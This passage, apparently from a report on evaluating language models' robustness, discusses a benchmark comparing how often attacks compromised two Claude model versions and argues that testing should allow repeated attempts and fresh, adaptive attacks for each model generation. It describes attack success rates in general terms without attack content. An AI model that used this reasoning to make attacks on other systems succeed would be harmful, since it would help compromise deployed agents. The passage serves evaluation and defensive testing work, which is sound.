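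The test should also allow for repeated attempts. *V³AST-Bench* compared Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on combinations of task and software set-up in which attacks had compromised both models at least once. The average share of compromised runs fell from 95.0% to 76.6%. That is progress, but an attacker who could make two independent attempts at a 76.6% success rate would still succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

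To check that resistance isn't limited to old attacks, the analyst can have people or an automated system develop new ones. The attackers should spend the same amount of effort on each generation and be free to adapt to the model they are attacking. Reusing attacks developed against the oldest model would favour the newer models, and searching for new attacks only against the newest model would make it look worse than its predecessors.
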